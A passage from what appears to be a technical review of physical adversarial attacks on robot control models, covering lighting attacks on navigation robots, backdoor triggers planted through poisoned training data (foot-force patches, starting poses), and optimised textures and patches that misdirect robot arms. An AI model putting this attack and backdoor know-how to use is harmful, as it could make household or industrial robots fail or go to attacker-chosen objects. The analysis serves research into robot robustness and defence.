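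In the steady version, the attacker tries slightly brighter and darker settings and moves toward whichever takes the robot further from its goal, giving more weight to errors late in the route. In the switching version, the attacker turns the light on or off at each step if doing so would make the robot face further away from its goal. Neither version needs access to the model's internal workings, but the attacker must know the robot's position and direction and be able to run the robot repeatedly.

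The table gives the share of episodes that succeeded under normal light but failed under attack. For comparison, Li and colleagues also tried setting one random brightness per episode and searching for disruptive wall textures.

| Model and task | Random brightness | Wall textures | Steady light | Steady light plus switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.2% | 54.9% | 60.4% | 96.2% |
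| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 23.8% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.2% | 37.6% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.3% | 54.0% | 68.8% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.1% | 45.5% | 57.5% | 74.8% |

These rates probably overstate the harm that any one light setting does. The search stops at the first brightness that makes the robot fail, so it can test several settings per episode, while the random baseline tests only one. For FLaRe's object search, a random brightness caused failure 12.2% of the time. Five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one failure 48% of the time, almost exactly the result for the steady attack. The models also choose actions partly at random, so some runs might fail on a second attempt even under normal light, but Li and colleagues report no such repeats.

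An attacker in a real home could rarely restart the robot from the same place to try one brightness after another. The random brightness setting is closer to the effect of a single change of light. In a preliminary test of SPOC, the success rate differed by nearly ten percentage points between the best and worst brightness levels, but it didn't steadily rise or fall from dark to bright.

Switching the light was most effective when the attacker could do it any number of times. In SPOC's object search, the failure rate was 63.2% with one switch per episode, 65.1% with three and 96.2% with no limit, but anyone in the room would notice a light that kept going on and off. The timing often mattered less than the number of switches. When the researchers made the same number of switches at random moments, the failure rate for this task was still 85.9%. Careful timing helped most when FLaRe had to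 fetch an object, raising the failure rate from 74.3% to 93.6%.

Li and colleagues chose lighting because it varies naturally in homes and because the attack doesn't require knowledge of the model's internal workings. They note that lighting affects a wider area than a local texture, but they don't argue that it solves the problem of changing viewpoints. An advantage across viewpoints can be inferred, because a change in the room's light affects every image the robot records there, even when the robot moves or furniture blocks part of its view. The effect on each image still depends on the camera's position, since the light falls on different surfaces in each view, and the model can react differently from one position to the next.

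The experiment doesn't measure this advantage, which would require comparing the light with a local object while varying the robot's route. The wall textures are a poor substitute for a local object because walls are also visible from most positions. The steady light beat them by only 2 to 15 percentage points. Real rooms have daylight, several lamps and shadows, and most cameras adjust their exposure, which could undo part of a steady change in brightness.

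Li and Jiang's AdvNav adds the same disturbance directly to every camera image. The disturbance looks like fog or dust on the lens and stays in the same place in the image as the robot moves. It caused one navigation model to fail in 49.7% of the runs that had succeeded without the attack, and two versions of another model to fail in 66.0% and 87.3% of such runs. Like other digital attacks, it avoids the viewpoint problem only because the attacker controls the camera's images.

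### Triggers the camera does not record

An attacker who controls training can also trigger a backdoor through a sense other than vision. StepTrigger, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the forces on a four-legged robot's feet. In simulation, the robot explores a room with a green ball and a blue cylinder that represents a person. The trigger is a patch of small stones or low spikes on the floor. When the robot walks across it, the forces on its feet differ from those on flat ground, and the backdoored model is supposed to send it towards the cylinder.

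This trigger's signal still varies, even though it has no visible front or back. Foot forces change with the robot's gait and balance, and starting, stopping or brushing against a wall can also produce unusual readings. Software therefore compares recent readings with those from normal walking and briefly stores any unusual ones in case the model misses them between decisions. The model receives this information along with a map and a list of objects seen. During training, Zhang and colleagues paired real crossings of the patch with movement towards the cylinder, and other contact events with ordinary destinations.

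The model chose the attacker's destination in 61 of 80 samples from crossings (76.3%). It did the same in 6 of 80 samples with other unusual contact (a false triggering rate of 7.5%) and in 1 of 80 samples of normal walking. These figures come from recorded inputs, and no robot walked during the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real crossing would give the model several chances to react. With three independent chances, the activation rate would rise to about 99%, but the false triggering rate for an equally long bump against a wall would rise to 21%.

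The 76.3% may also be too high for new crossings. Zhang and colleagues collected 124 positive examples, and their description of the training data implies that they trained on all of them. They describe the 80 positive test samples as held out, but the source of these samples is unclear. If the two sets overlap, the test partly measures performance on examples the model was trained on.

The researchers ran the complete system in simulation and saw the robot turn towards the cylinder after crossing the patch, but they give no success rate, and the robot's route didn't cross the patch reliably. The patch also has to suit the robot's legs, because sparse stones may produce too weak a signal and tall ones can make the robot fall. The robot no longer has to see the trigger, but it does have to step on it. It must also have seen the cylinder, although the system remembers where it last saw each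 object.

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly altered starting pose as the trigger for attacks on robot arms. On five real tasks, this trigger caused failure in about 90% to 98% of trials, compared with 36% to 76% for visual triggers, but the advantage largely disappeared in simulation. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reproduced the attack on recorded data. The pose trigger had a success rate of 86% on one task and 74% on another, compared with 38% and 82% for a visual patch.

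### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who uses these signals doesn't have to make an object look right from every side, but needs other kinds of control. The lighting attack requires control of the lamps and, in the form tested, repeated runs of the robot. StepTrigger requires influence over the training data and a place on the floor where the robot will walk. The starting-pose attack requires poisoned training data and someone who can set the arm's position, such as the maintenance technician Guo and colleagues suggest. By comparison, someone who has already made a patch for a known model only has to stick it on a television.

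The attacker also has less choice about what happens and when. The room's light affects every robot there, whatever its task, and the experiments only made robots fail, without leading any to a chosen place. StepTrigger does let the attacker choose a destination, but an ordinary collision can set it off, and small bumps are more common in a house than one particular yoga ball. The starting pose takes effect before the arm has moved, so the attacker can't use it to target one object on the table.

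Objects give an attacker more control over where an attack begins, but not always over where the robot goes next. A ball beside a doorway can stop a robot there. Guiding it onwards is harder. Even with full access to the model and an altered sofa or table filling much of the view, Yang and colleagues brought the robot to the intended destination only about one time in five.

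## A flat patch and a textured bottle seen by a wrist camera

Many robot arms carry a camera on the wrist, just behind the gripper. It gives a close view of whatever the gripper is about to touch, but the view changes every time the arm moves. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) avoided this problem in its tests of models that use both a fixed camera and a wrist camera. It pasted a separate digital patch into each camera's images because keeping one patch aligned in both views during a run was not feasible.

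Lee and colleagues placed adversarial objects in the scene of a robot with a wrist camera and measured how the attack's success changed with the viewing angle. In simulation, a flat patch drew the arm towards itself in 73.0% of runs when the camera saw it almost head-on, and in 10.6% when seen from the side. A solid object with an adversarial texture lost less of its effect, but still more than half.

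### One task and two objects

The model under attack is a small visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images directly into arm movements. It processes images with ResNet18 and was trained by reinforcement learning for a single task, moving the gripper to a goal object such as a soup can. The attacker places a second object in the scene to make the arm go there instead.

The study reports two rates. Targeted success is the share of runs in which the arm reaches the attacker's object. Task failure is the share in which the attack keeps the arm from its goal, wherever the arm ends up. In the real-robot trials, the arm counted as reaching an object if the gripper came within 10 cm of it and no other object was closer.

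Comparing a flat patch with a solid object is difficult because attackers often make flat patches by warping a picture and solid textures by rendering a 3D model, so a difference in results could come from the method rather than the shape. Yuan and Zhang also found warping badly misleading in close, steep views. Lee's team avoided warping by treating the flat patch as the top face of a thin slab. They optimised the slab and the solid object in the same renderer, under otherwise identical conditions.

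### Success by viewing angle

The table gives both rates for each range of angles. The second column shows the flat patch's apparent area relative to its head-on area, calculated with the cosine rule at the middle of each range.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch's remaining area | Flat patch, targeted success | Solid object, targeted success | Flat patch, task failure | Solid object, task failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
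| 0–10° | 100% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 10–20° | 97% | 61.4% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| 20–30° | 91% | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| 30–40° | 82% | 46.4% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| 40–50° | 71% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 50–60° | 57% | 27.0% | 51.0% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| 60–70° | 42% | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 17% | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |

The flat patch's percentages are consistent with 500 runs per angle range, and most of the solid object's with 100, so differences of a few points mean little. The two objects' percentages are too close to tell apart at 0–10°, and the solid object's rise from 62% to 64% is probably noise. The 25-point gap at 60–70° is much too large to be noise.

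Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the flat patch shrinking and distorting in the image. That is surely part of the cause, but the patch's success falls faster than its area in the image. At 40–50°, it keeps 71% of its head-on area but only 42% of its head-on success. A run contains many images, so a small loss in each could add up to a large one. The policy may also respond differently to a slanted pattern before it has shrunk much, as the matching tests on ordinary objects suggested.

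The patch also stops redirecting the arm sooner than it stops disrupting the task. At 70–90°, the flat patch still made the arm fail in 44.2% of runs, but the arm went to the patch in only about a quarter of those failures. Some of the other failures may have happened even without the patch, since a steep starting view could make the task harder. A change of angle therefore protects less against an attacker who only wants the robot to fail than against one who wants it to go somewhere in particular.

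An earlier study, *Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021), found an even sharper limit. It digitally inserted flat patches into still images and tested them on a classifier at every tilt, in steps of 3°. For the five labels easiest to produce, optimising the patches over tilts of up to 60° to either side, instead of only head-on, raised average success over all angles from 34% to 52%. Success still dropped steeply at around 60° and was almost always zero by 70°.

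The same study also turned patches within their own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. Optimising the patches over all 360 degrees of rotation then raised average success for the five easiest labels from 8% to 81%. Turning a patch this way loses no detail, unlike tilting it, which squeezes the pattern into fewer pixels.

Lee's flat patch did slightly better than this limit, with 10.6% targeted success beyond 70°. If the angle ranges refer to the start of a run, the arm's movement could explain the difference, because it may bring the camera to a better view. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also reports that printed patches against person detectors can keep some effect at extreme angles, though their designers expected the strongest attacks head-on.

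### Why the solid object weakens too

The solid object's targeted success fell from 78.0% to 34.2%, and shrinkage probably can't account for that. Suppose the object was a cube, like one of those the team later tested on a real arm. Seen from straight above, a cube shows only its top face, which would explain why it did about as well as the flat patch there. As the camera moves down to the side, the top face narrows and a side face comes into view. Ignoring perspective, the cube's area relative to the view from above is

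cos φ + sin φ,

which comes to about 1.33 at 65°. The cube fills a third more of the image at that angle than it does from above, yet the attack succeeded about half as often.

Lee and colleagues don't explain this decline. One possible cause is that optimising for different views changes the pattern in conflicting ways. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, using textures that hide cars from detectors. Each view shows only part of the surface, so each optimisation step can improve only that part. Where two views overlap, the update for one may reverse the update for the other.

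EOT averages these changes, and the average can be small. If the changes computed from two views are equal in size but point 120° apart, their average is half as long as either one. It also points 60° away from each, so it moves the pattern only a quarter as far along either change's direction as that change alone would. If the two changes point in opposite directions, they cancel out.

The method of Liang and colleagues starts with the views in which the attack is weakest, then removes from each later view's change any part that repeats or opposes the earlier changes. Together with a correction for distance, this raised attack success by an average of 11.03% across angles and 13.46% across distances, compared with the best earlier methods. So conflict between views probably weakens attacks. It is uncertain whether this explains the decline on the robot arm, since Liang's team worked with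 cars and detectors.

Textured clothing shows a similar loss. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues printed a repeating pattern over whole outfits to hide the wearer from a detector. Averaged over distances from 3.5 to 41 m, the outfit succeeded 76% of the time from the front and back and 61% from the side. A person also looks narrower from the side, so the smaller visible area may explain more of the drop here than it does for a cube.

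### Optimising the far views first

Wrapping a pattern around an object does not prevent the camera from losing fine detail with distance. At 80 cm, the camera in the earlier example would blur black and white stripes 2 mm wide into grey but still show stripes 2 cm wide.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that near and far views conflict whenever the best coarse pattern differs between them. Each step that improves the pattern for near views may then spoil its coarse part, which is all that far views show.

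Stronger random variation does not solve this. Cheng's team strengthened the random changes of colour and noise used when optimising an ordinary patch. Its average success fell from 22% to 10% when the changes were three times as strong, and to 8% when they were ten times as strong. Simulating how air and a camera alter a distant image raised success from the original 22% to 65%. Using the coarse pattern mainly for far views and the fine detail mainly for near ones raised it to 74%.

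The wrist-camera attack uses a related idea over a much shorter range. Like EOT, it averages over many views, but it shifts from mostly far views to mostly near ones as the optimisation proceeds. The far views can shape only the coarse pattern, and the near views then add detail. The table compares this order with its reverse and with sampling all distances evenly throughout.

| Arm's starting distance | All distances mixed | Near views first | Far views first |
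|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 56.0% | 54.4% | 61.6% |
| 36–47 cm | 69.2% | 59.2% | 76.6% |
| 47–58 cm | 73.8% | 67.4% | 82.2% |
| 58–69 cm | 75.0% | 64.8% | 84.2% |
| 69–80 cm | 94.6% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| Average targeted success | 73.7% | 67.0% | 80.4% |

Starting with the far views scored almost seven points higher than mixing far and near views, while starting with the near views scored almost seven points lower. Dividing the work into stages therefore helped only when the far views came first. Lee and colleagues found that fine detail learned early became blurred when the far views followed.

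The attack also worked best when the arm started far away, even though objects look smaller from a distance. The finished texture shifted the arm's commanded motion more from close up, by an average of 0.53 on the study's scale from the nearest starting range and 0.35 from the farthest. But an arm that starts 30 cm away may reach its goal within a few movements, while one that starts 75 cm away gives the attack longer to change its path. If that is right, the attack's success at each starting distance depends on both the strength of the pattern and the time it has to work, so it can't be used to measure how visible the pattern is at that distance.

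### Keeping the object in view

An attacker who tries only to make the arm's movements as wrong as possible may defeat their own attack, because a wrong movement can turn the camera away from the object that caused it.

Lee and colleagues tested such an untargeted attack. Let *a* be the arm's movement when the adversarial object is in the image, and *a*₀ its movement for a normal image. Let *g* measure how much of the policy's attention falls on the goal, and let λ set how much that matters. The optimisation lowers

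−|*a* − *a*₀|² + λ·*g*,

so it favours any movement far from the correct one and any pattern that distracts from the goal. Nothing in this expression depends on where the arm goes. The main attack instead favours movement towards the adversarial object.

The untargeted texture made the arm fail in 15.2% of runs, compared with 81.8% for the targeted one. The untargeted texture brought the arm to the adversarial object in only 0.04% of runs, probably a single run out of 2,500. The study's explanation is that the untargeted attack causes only brief disturbances. Once the object leaves the frame, the policy gets an ordinary image again and recovers.

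With the 58° field of view from the earlier example, an object 50 cm from the camera leaves the image once it is about 28 cm to one side of centre. At 25 cm, about 14 cm is enough. An arm that swings in an arbitrary direction can easily move that far. An arm that moves towards the object keeps it in the image and makes it larger, which strengthens the attack. Similarly, the plan to pick up the knife brought Zhan and colleagues' household agent closer to its trigger.

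The untargeted attack was designed to change movement as much as possible, yet the change averaged 0.04, compared with 0.45 for the targeted attack. The comparison can't establish whether this is because the object was out of the frame for most of each run or because the optimisation produced a weak pattern. Measuring the change only in images that contain the object would separate the two explanations.

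Recovery also depends on what the arm did during the attack. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) pasted a digital patch into both camera images of a robot model in simulation, then removed it. After about two seconds under the patch, the robot completed only 36.2% of a set of long tasks. It completed 89.9% when the researchers instead added random errors of the same size to its movements, and 87.0% when those errors always pointed in the same direction. The patch had therefore pushed the robot into situations that were unusually hard to recover from.

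This limits what we can conclude from the reaching policy's recoveries. An arm that has strayed through empty space can usually turn back, but one that has knocked over a bottle halfway through a longer task may be unable to finish. Wu's digital patch also stayed at a fixed place in the image, so a physical object that drops out of view after a fraction of a second might do much less harm.

An attacker who can touch the robot can keep a patch in view without steering the robot, by attaching the patch to the gripper. Tae and Lee (2026) propose this in *DRIFT*. The patch stays at the same place in the wrist camera's image however the arm moves, though they tested the idea by pasting the patch into the image. Placement in the scene can also help, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *One Patch, Many Policies*. Their flat patch disrupted far more tasks when it lay under an object the robot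 had to approach than when it lay elsewhere on the table.

### Other networks and other shapes

In all these results, the attacker has the policy and can compute how each change to the texture affects it. To test how much this access matters, Lee and colleagues optimised a texture on the ResNet18 policy and tried it on policies built on other image networks. Targeted success was 79.1% on the original and 71.2% on ResNet34, a deeper version of the same design. It was 59.7% on VGG16 and 56.7% on Inception-v3, which are built differently. Guessing the wrong network therefore lowers targeted success by 8 to 22 percentage points, at least when the policies do the same kind of task.

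Irregular shapes reduced success by a similar amount, to 60.0% for a textured dog and 63.2% for a duck. Legs, heads and beaks hide parts of the surface from some sides, which happens less with a cube or a bottle-shaped cylinder, so the changing view may also contribute to this drop. But the shapes also differ in how much surface they have for the pattern, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

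Replacing the single wrist camera with a stereo pair made the arm harder to steer, cutting targeted success to 63.3%, but task failure barely changed, at 78.9%.

### Trials on a real arm

The team then tested textured objects on a Fetch robot, a wheeled research robot with one arm, using a camera on its wrist. The goal was a can of tomato soup in one task and a cube-shaped object in the other. For each task, they tried an adversarial cube and an adversarial cylinder 30 times each, using five starting arm positions and six object arrangements. Each cell of the table gives targeted success first, then task failure.

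| Condition | Soup-can task | Cube task |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cube | 60% / 73% | 50% / 60% |
| Adversarial cylinder | 73% / 77% | 53% / 63% |
| Adversarial object moved during the run | 47% / 60% | 40% / 50% |
| 40–70% of the object hidden | 43% / 57% | 37% / 50% |
| Steady dim or bright light | 50–57% / 67–73% | 47–53% / 60–67% |
| Changing light | 37% / 50% | 33% / 50% |

In the first two rows, the arm went to the attacker's object in 71 of 120 runs. Simulation had predicted rates between 72% and 76% for the same four combinations, and the measured rates were 3 to 23 points lower. The researchers suggest lighting, shadows and print quality as causes. With 30 runs per combination, a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 67%, and the cylinder's small advantage over the cube could easily be due to chance.

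These are still strong results for a physical attack. An arm rarely ends up at the wrong object by accident. In simulation, even the untargeted texture, which was optimised to disturb the arm, almost never sent it to the wrong object. The targeted successes on the real robot are therefore much better evidence of an effect than the failure rates, which can include ordinary mistakes.

The attack also worked when a box covered about half of the object. This may be because the texture was optimised from many sides, so it already had to work when the camera saw only part of it.

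Changing light weakened the attack more than any steady light did. The researchers had varied the lighting during optimisation, and the texture worked about equally well in dim and bright rooms, but targeted success dropped to about a third under a screen whose light kept changing. A run under changing light includes many lighting conditions rather than one, and if the texture fails in a few of them, the arm may have time to turn back to its goal.

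The physical trials used only solid objects, so the comparison between flat and solid at each angle comes entirely from simulation. The trials also covered just two simple shapes and one policy, which was trained only to reach for objects. It never had to grasp an object, follow an instruction or choose the object a person had asked for.

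## Textured objects and placed patches against language-instructed robot arms

When a vision-language-action model moves a bowl to a plate, the bowl turns with the gripper, so its visible side changes even for a fixed camera. Two studies from 2026 try to keep an attack working under these conditions. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) optimises the surface of the object the robot must handle. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu and colleagues) keeps a flat printed patch but puts it under an object the robot must approach. Both studies test their attacks on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

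Both attacks work in simulation, but it is less clear how many of the failures are caused by the optimised pattern, because these robots also fail without an attack, and some fail much more often when anything in the scene looks unfamiliar.

### A gradient for the object's surface

To improve a texture step by step, an attacker has to know how a small change to each colour on the object would change the robot's movement. Let *T* be the texture, *O* the camera image, *a* the movement that the model chooses and *L* the attacker's loss. The chain rule gives

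∂*L*/∂*T* = (∂*L*/∂*a*) · (∂*a*/∂*O*) · (∂*O*/∂*T*).

An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute ∂*L*/∂*a* and ∂*a*/∂*O*, but ∂*O*/∂*T*, the effect of the texture on the image, has to come from the program that draws the scene. LIBERO runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo, which outputs pixels but not how those pixels depend on a surface's colours. The attacker could estimate ∂*O*/∂*T* by changing each colour value slightly and redrawing the image, but a 256 by 256 pixel texture has 196,608 colour values, so each step of the optimisation would take that many redraws.

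Chen and colleagues solve this by adding a second renderer, Nvdiffrast, which does calculate these derivatives. MuJoCo still draws the whole scene and moves the robot. Nvdiffrast draws only the target object, with the same position, camera and lighting, and software pastes the result over the original object. If *m* is 1 at pixels that show the object and 0 everywhere else, the combined image is

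*O* = *m* · (object from Nvdiffrast) + (1 − *m*) · (scene from MuJoCo).

Only the object's pixels depend on the texture, so ∂*O*/∂*T* is the derivative from Nvdiffrast multiplied by the mask *m*. MuJoCo supplies this mask, so the parts of the object that the gripper hides should not contribute to ∂*O*/∂*T*.

The method depends on close agreement between the two renderers, because a texture optimised on inaccurate images of an object is less effective on accurate ones. When Chen and colleagues left out the geometric alignment, the failure rate under attack dropped from 88.1% to 65.8%, and without matched lighting it dropped to 76.8%. With the object's ordinary colours, switching from MuJoCo's images to the combined ones raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points in any group of tasks.

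### Why the grasp counts more

A LIBERO task lasts hundreds of frames, and a wrong movement does more harm in some frames than in others. For example, if the arm closes its gripper 2 cm to one side of the bowl, it lifts nothing, and the rest of the task fails.

Tex3D therefore gives more weight to frames in which the image changes quickly or the speed of change jumps. A pretrained network turns the image at time *t* into features *f*(*t*), and the method computes

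speed(*t*) = |*f*(*t*+1) − *f*(*t*−1)| / 2,

jump(*t*) = |speed(*t*) − speed(*t*−1)|.

It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and bases the frame's weight on the larger one. In a sample run, the weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 as the arm reached for the object, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 while the arm carried the object and 0.20 as it put the object down. The grasp gets a high weight because the images change abruptly there, not because the formula refers to grasping.

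Plain EOT weights views only by how often it samples them. Tex3D still averages over several camera views at each moment and varies the object's position, the brightness and the blur, but it concentrates on the moments when a mistake is hardest to undo. This loosens the consistency requirement, because the texture no longer has to work equally well in every view in *V*.

The weighting helps moderately. OpenVLA failed in 88.1% of runs with it, 82.1% with equal weights and 73.7% with random ones. A texture optimised on a single frame still made it fail in 69.0% of runs. Against π0.5, a newer model that was harder to disrupt, the single-frame texture caused failures in 45.4% of runs and the full method in 69.3%, so covering the whole run made a bigger difference than it did for OpenVLA.

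### Failures with and without an attack

These percentages count every failed run, including those that would have failed anyway. The table gives the failure rates over all four task groups. Its last column shows the share of successes with a random-noise texture that the optimised texture removed.

| Model | Ordinary object | Random noise | Tex3D | Successes removed, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
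| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 83% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 74% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 68% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 67% |

OpenVLA has the highest failure rate under attack partly because it is the weakest model even without one. On the Long tasks, it failed in 45.4% of runs with ordinary objects and 90.9% with the adversarial texture. But random noise had little effect on any of the four models, while the optimised texture turned at least two thirds of the remaining successes into failures. This is good evidence that the optimisation itself causes most of the added failures in Tex3D.

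Chen and colleagues also made a targeted version, meant to guide the arm along a path the attacker chooses. It raised OpenVLA's failure rate slightly further, to 90.5%, and the model's commands stayed close to the chosen ones on average. But the main result is again a failure rate, which can include failures where the arm didn't go where the attacker wanted.

In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured task failure and the direction of the arm's movement separately. They optimised the surface of a bowl to make OpenVLA move its arm upwards. The model's success on the Spatial tasks dropped from 84% to 25%, but the texture shifted its movements slightly downwards on average. On π0.5, the same kind of attack did push the arm upwards. With a textured plate, π0.5 succeeded on 33% of the Spatial tasks when the texture was optimised to push the arm upwards and 91% when it was optimised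 to push the arm downwards, probably because the arm has to move down to reach the objects anyway.

Tex3D needs a separate texture for each task. This is a practical limit because an attacker who leaves a bowl in someone's kitchen can't know what the owner will ask the robot to do with it. UniTexture removes this limit by using a single pattern for all ten tasks in a group. It reduced average task success from 90.0% to 48.4% across two models, two objects and two groups of tasks.

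### Moving the camera and the object

Chen and colleagues compared Tex3D with a flat patch from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025). From the original view, the patch was the stronger attack, with a failure rate of 100%. The rate fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when the objects turned. Tex3D's failure rate stayed between about 81% and 88% whether the researchers changed the camera angle, turned the object or moved it. In the wrist-camera tests by Lee and colleagues, a solid object also kept more of its effect than a flat one.

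However, the comparison lacks a baseline for the changed camera angles, and moving the camera can cause failures by itself. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary models without an attack. They moved the fixed camera up to twice as far away, shifted it 15° to 75° around the scene, or turned it 2° to 10° in place. Averaged over these changes, OpenVLA's success rate dropped from 76.5% to 1.1%. At a success rate that low, any attack would appear to work almost perfectly, as would a harmless object such as a blank sheet of paper.

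Chen and colleagues must have used milder changes, since their robot still succeeded in about a third of the runs with the flat patch. But the failure rate without an attack probably rose above the usual 24.1%. If it rose to 50%, the flat patch would have spoiled about 35% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and Tex3D, with a failure rate of 81%, would have spoiled 62%. The texture would still be clearly better, but both attacks would be weaker than their failure rates suggest. The patch would also have lost more of its effect than the drop in its failure rate from 100% to 67.4% implies.

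Newer models reduce this problem. *E0.5* (2026) reports a success rate of 84.37% under the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, a model trained with one camera position succeeded 16.8% of the time under these changes, and training on matched views of the same scenes raised this to 87.2%. Testing Tex3D on a model that handles camera changes this well could separate the texture's effect from the camera's much more clearly.

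Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed the objects and tested them with a Franka arm and a single camera. The table gives the range of failure rates when they shifted the objects.

| Attack | Failure rate on the physical arm |
|---|---|
| Tex3D | 66.8–67.6% |
| Flat patch | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch optimised with EOT | 49.8–56.6% |

EOT made the patch more effective, but still less effective than the textured object. The textured object's advantage of at least ten points is probably real, because the researchers ran each task 100 times. Shifting an object changes its position in the image and, to some extent, which side the camera sees, but it is a weaker test of viewpoint than moving the camera around the object.

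This comparison also leaves out how often the arm fails with ordinary objects, which affects how much of the failure can be attributed to the attacks. In the AttackVLA trials, a similar arm failed 40% of the time without any trigger. If that rate applied here, the flat patch would have had almost no effect in its least effective position, while Tex3D would have caused about 45% of the otherwise successful runs to fail.

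### One patch in two cameras

Many newer models use a wrist camera as well as a fixed one, so an attack that affects only one of them may leave the robot with enough visual information to complete its task. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's images with black frames, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks using the wrist camera.

The Object-Associated Patch Attack uses one patch, a square 25 cm across, and calculates how it looks to both cameras. Software finds where the patch's corners fall in each image and warps the pattern to fit. It then compares distances at every pixel. The patch is visible only where

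distance to the patch ≤ distance to the scene + a small tolerance,

so a bowl standing on the patch hides the part behind it. Liu and colleagues use warping, the shortcut that Yuan and Zhang found unreliable, only while optimising the patch. For the tests, they put the finished patch into the simulated scene as an object and let the simulator draw it, so their success rates don't depend on the shortcut.

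The optimisation uses FastWAM, a world action model, which is a robot policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change. Let *H* be the features from which FastWAM computes its movements in an ordinary scene, and *H*′ the same features when the patch is present. One version of the attack makes

1 − cos(*H*′, *H*)

as large as possible, averaged over recorded moments from the ten Long tasks. The other version maximises the size of the difference between *H*′ and *H*, relative to the size of *H*. Neither specifies a wrong movement, so one pattern can disrupt tasks that need quite different movements.

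The patch's size helps too. From 1 m away and at a viewing angle of 60°, the camera in the first section's example would record a 25 cm patch as about 1,250 pixels, or a little over six tiles, though the object on top would hide some of it. A 10 cm patch would cover one tile.

The patch's location made a large difference. The researchers tested the size-based version on five models, using the same pattern at the same physical size each time. Average success was 38% with the patch under a task object, compared with 72% when it was fixed at the centre of the table, 80% at the lower left and 85% at the lower right. This could be because an object's surroundings matter to a robot that is about to grasp it, or because the wrist camera gets a closer view of the patch as the arm approaches. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

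### How much of the damage is adversarial?

Liu and colleagues tested a patch of random colours with the same size and placement as the optimised patch, a control that many studies of physical attacks lack. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed. "Optimised patch" refers to whichever of the two versions was stronger against that model. The last column shows the drop in task completion caused by the random patch as a share of the drop caused by the optimised one.

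| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Share of the drop from a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 53% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 11% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 19% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 24% |

Against FastWAM, the optimised patch lowered success by 63 percentage points, and a random pattern lowered it by 33. An attacker could therefore get more than half of the apparent effect without optimising a patch or having access to the model, for example by putting a brightly coloured placemat under the right bowl. Placement mattered more than the pattern for this model, which completed 62% of its tasks with a random patch under the object but at least 73% with an optimised patch elsewhere on the table.

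The optimised patch lowered the other four models' success by 38 to 56 points more than the random patch did, even though the attacker had no access to those models during the optimisation. On FastWAM, the model used to make the patch, the extra drop was only 30 points. That comparison is a little unfair because FastWAM had fewer successes left to lose after the random patch. The optimised patch removed 48% of those remaining successes for FastWAM and between 44% and 68% for the others. The pattern therefore transfers well, and FastWAM stands out mainly because any unfamiliar square on the table lowers its success so much.

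The average for FastWAM also hides large differences between tasks. On the Object tasks, FastWAM succeeded 96% of the time without a patch, 69% with the random patch and 8% with the better optimised one. On the Spatial tasks, the figures were 98%, 55% and 49%. With 100 runs per condition, the difference between 55% and 49% could be due to chance, and the success rate with the other optimised patch was 58%. The evidence for an adversarial effect is therefore very strong for the Object tasks and close to absent for the Spatial tasks, which require the model to pick out an object by its position.

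Textured objects show a similar split between models. In tests by Dai and colleagues, a surface of random noise lowered OpenVLA's average success from 82% to about 66%, and the optimised texture lowered it to 41%, so unfamiliarity alone accounts for roughly 40% of the total drop. For π0.5, noise lowered success only from 98% to 97%, while the optimised texture lowered it to 56%. The total drop was about the same for both models, but almost none of π0.5's drop came from unfamiliarity alone.

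A control from one study can't replace a control in another, because the same noise may be harmless to one model and ruinous to another. Its effect also depends on the object. For OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks, noise on a plate made no difference compared with the plate's normal surface drawn by the same renderer, but noise on a bowl lowered success from 77% to 53%.

Whether the pattern was optimised matters for judging the threat. Anyone can leave a patterned cloth on a table, so accidents will happen without an attacker, though training on more varied scenes should reduce them. A patch that works because of its particular pattern takes more skill to make, and a model that ignores ordinary clutter, such as π0.5, can still be vulnerable to it.

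### Choosing which object the robot drops

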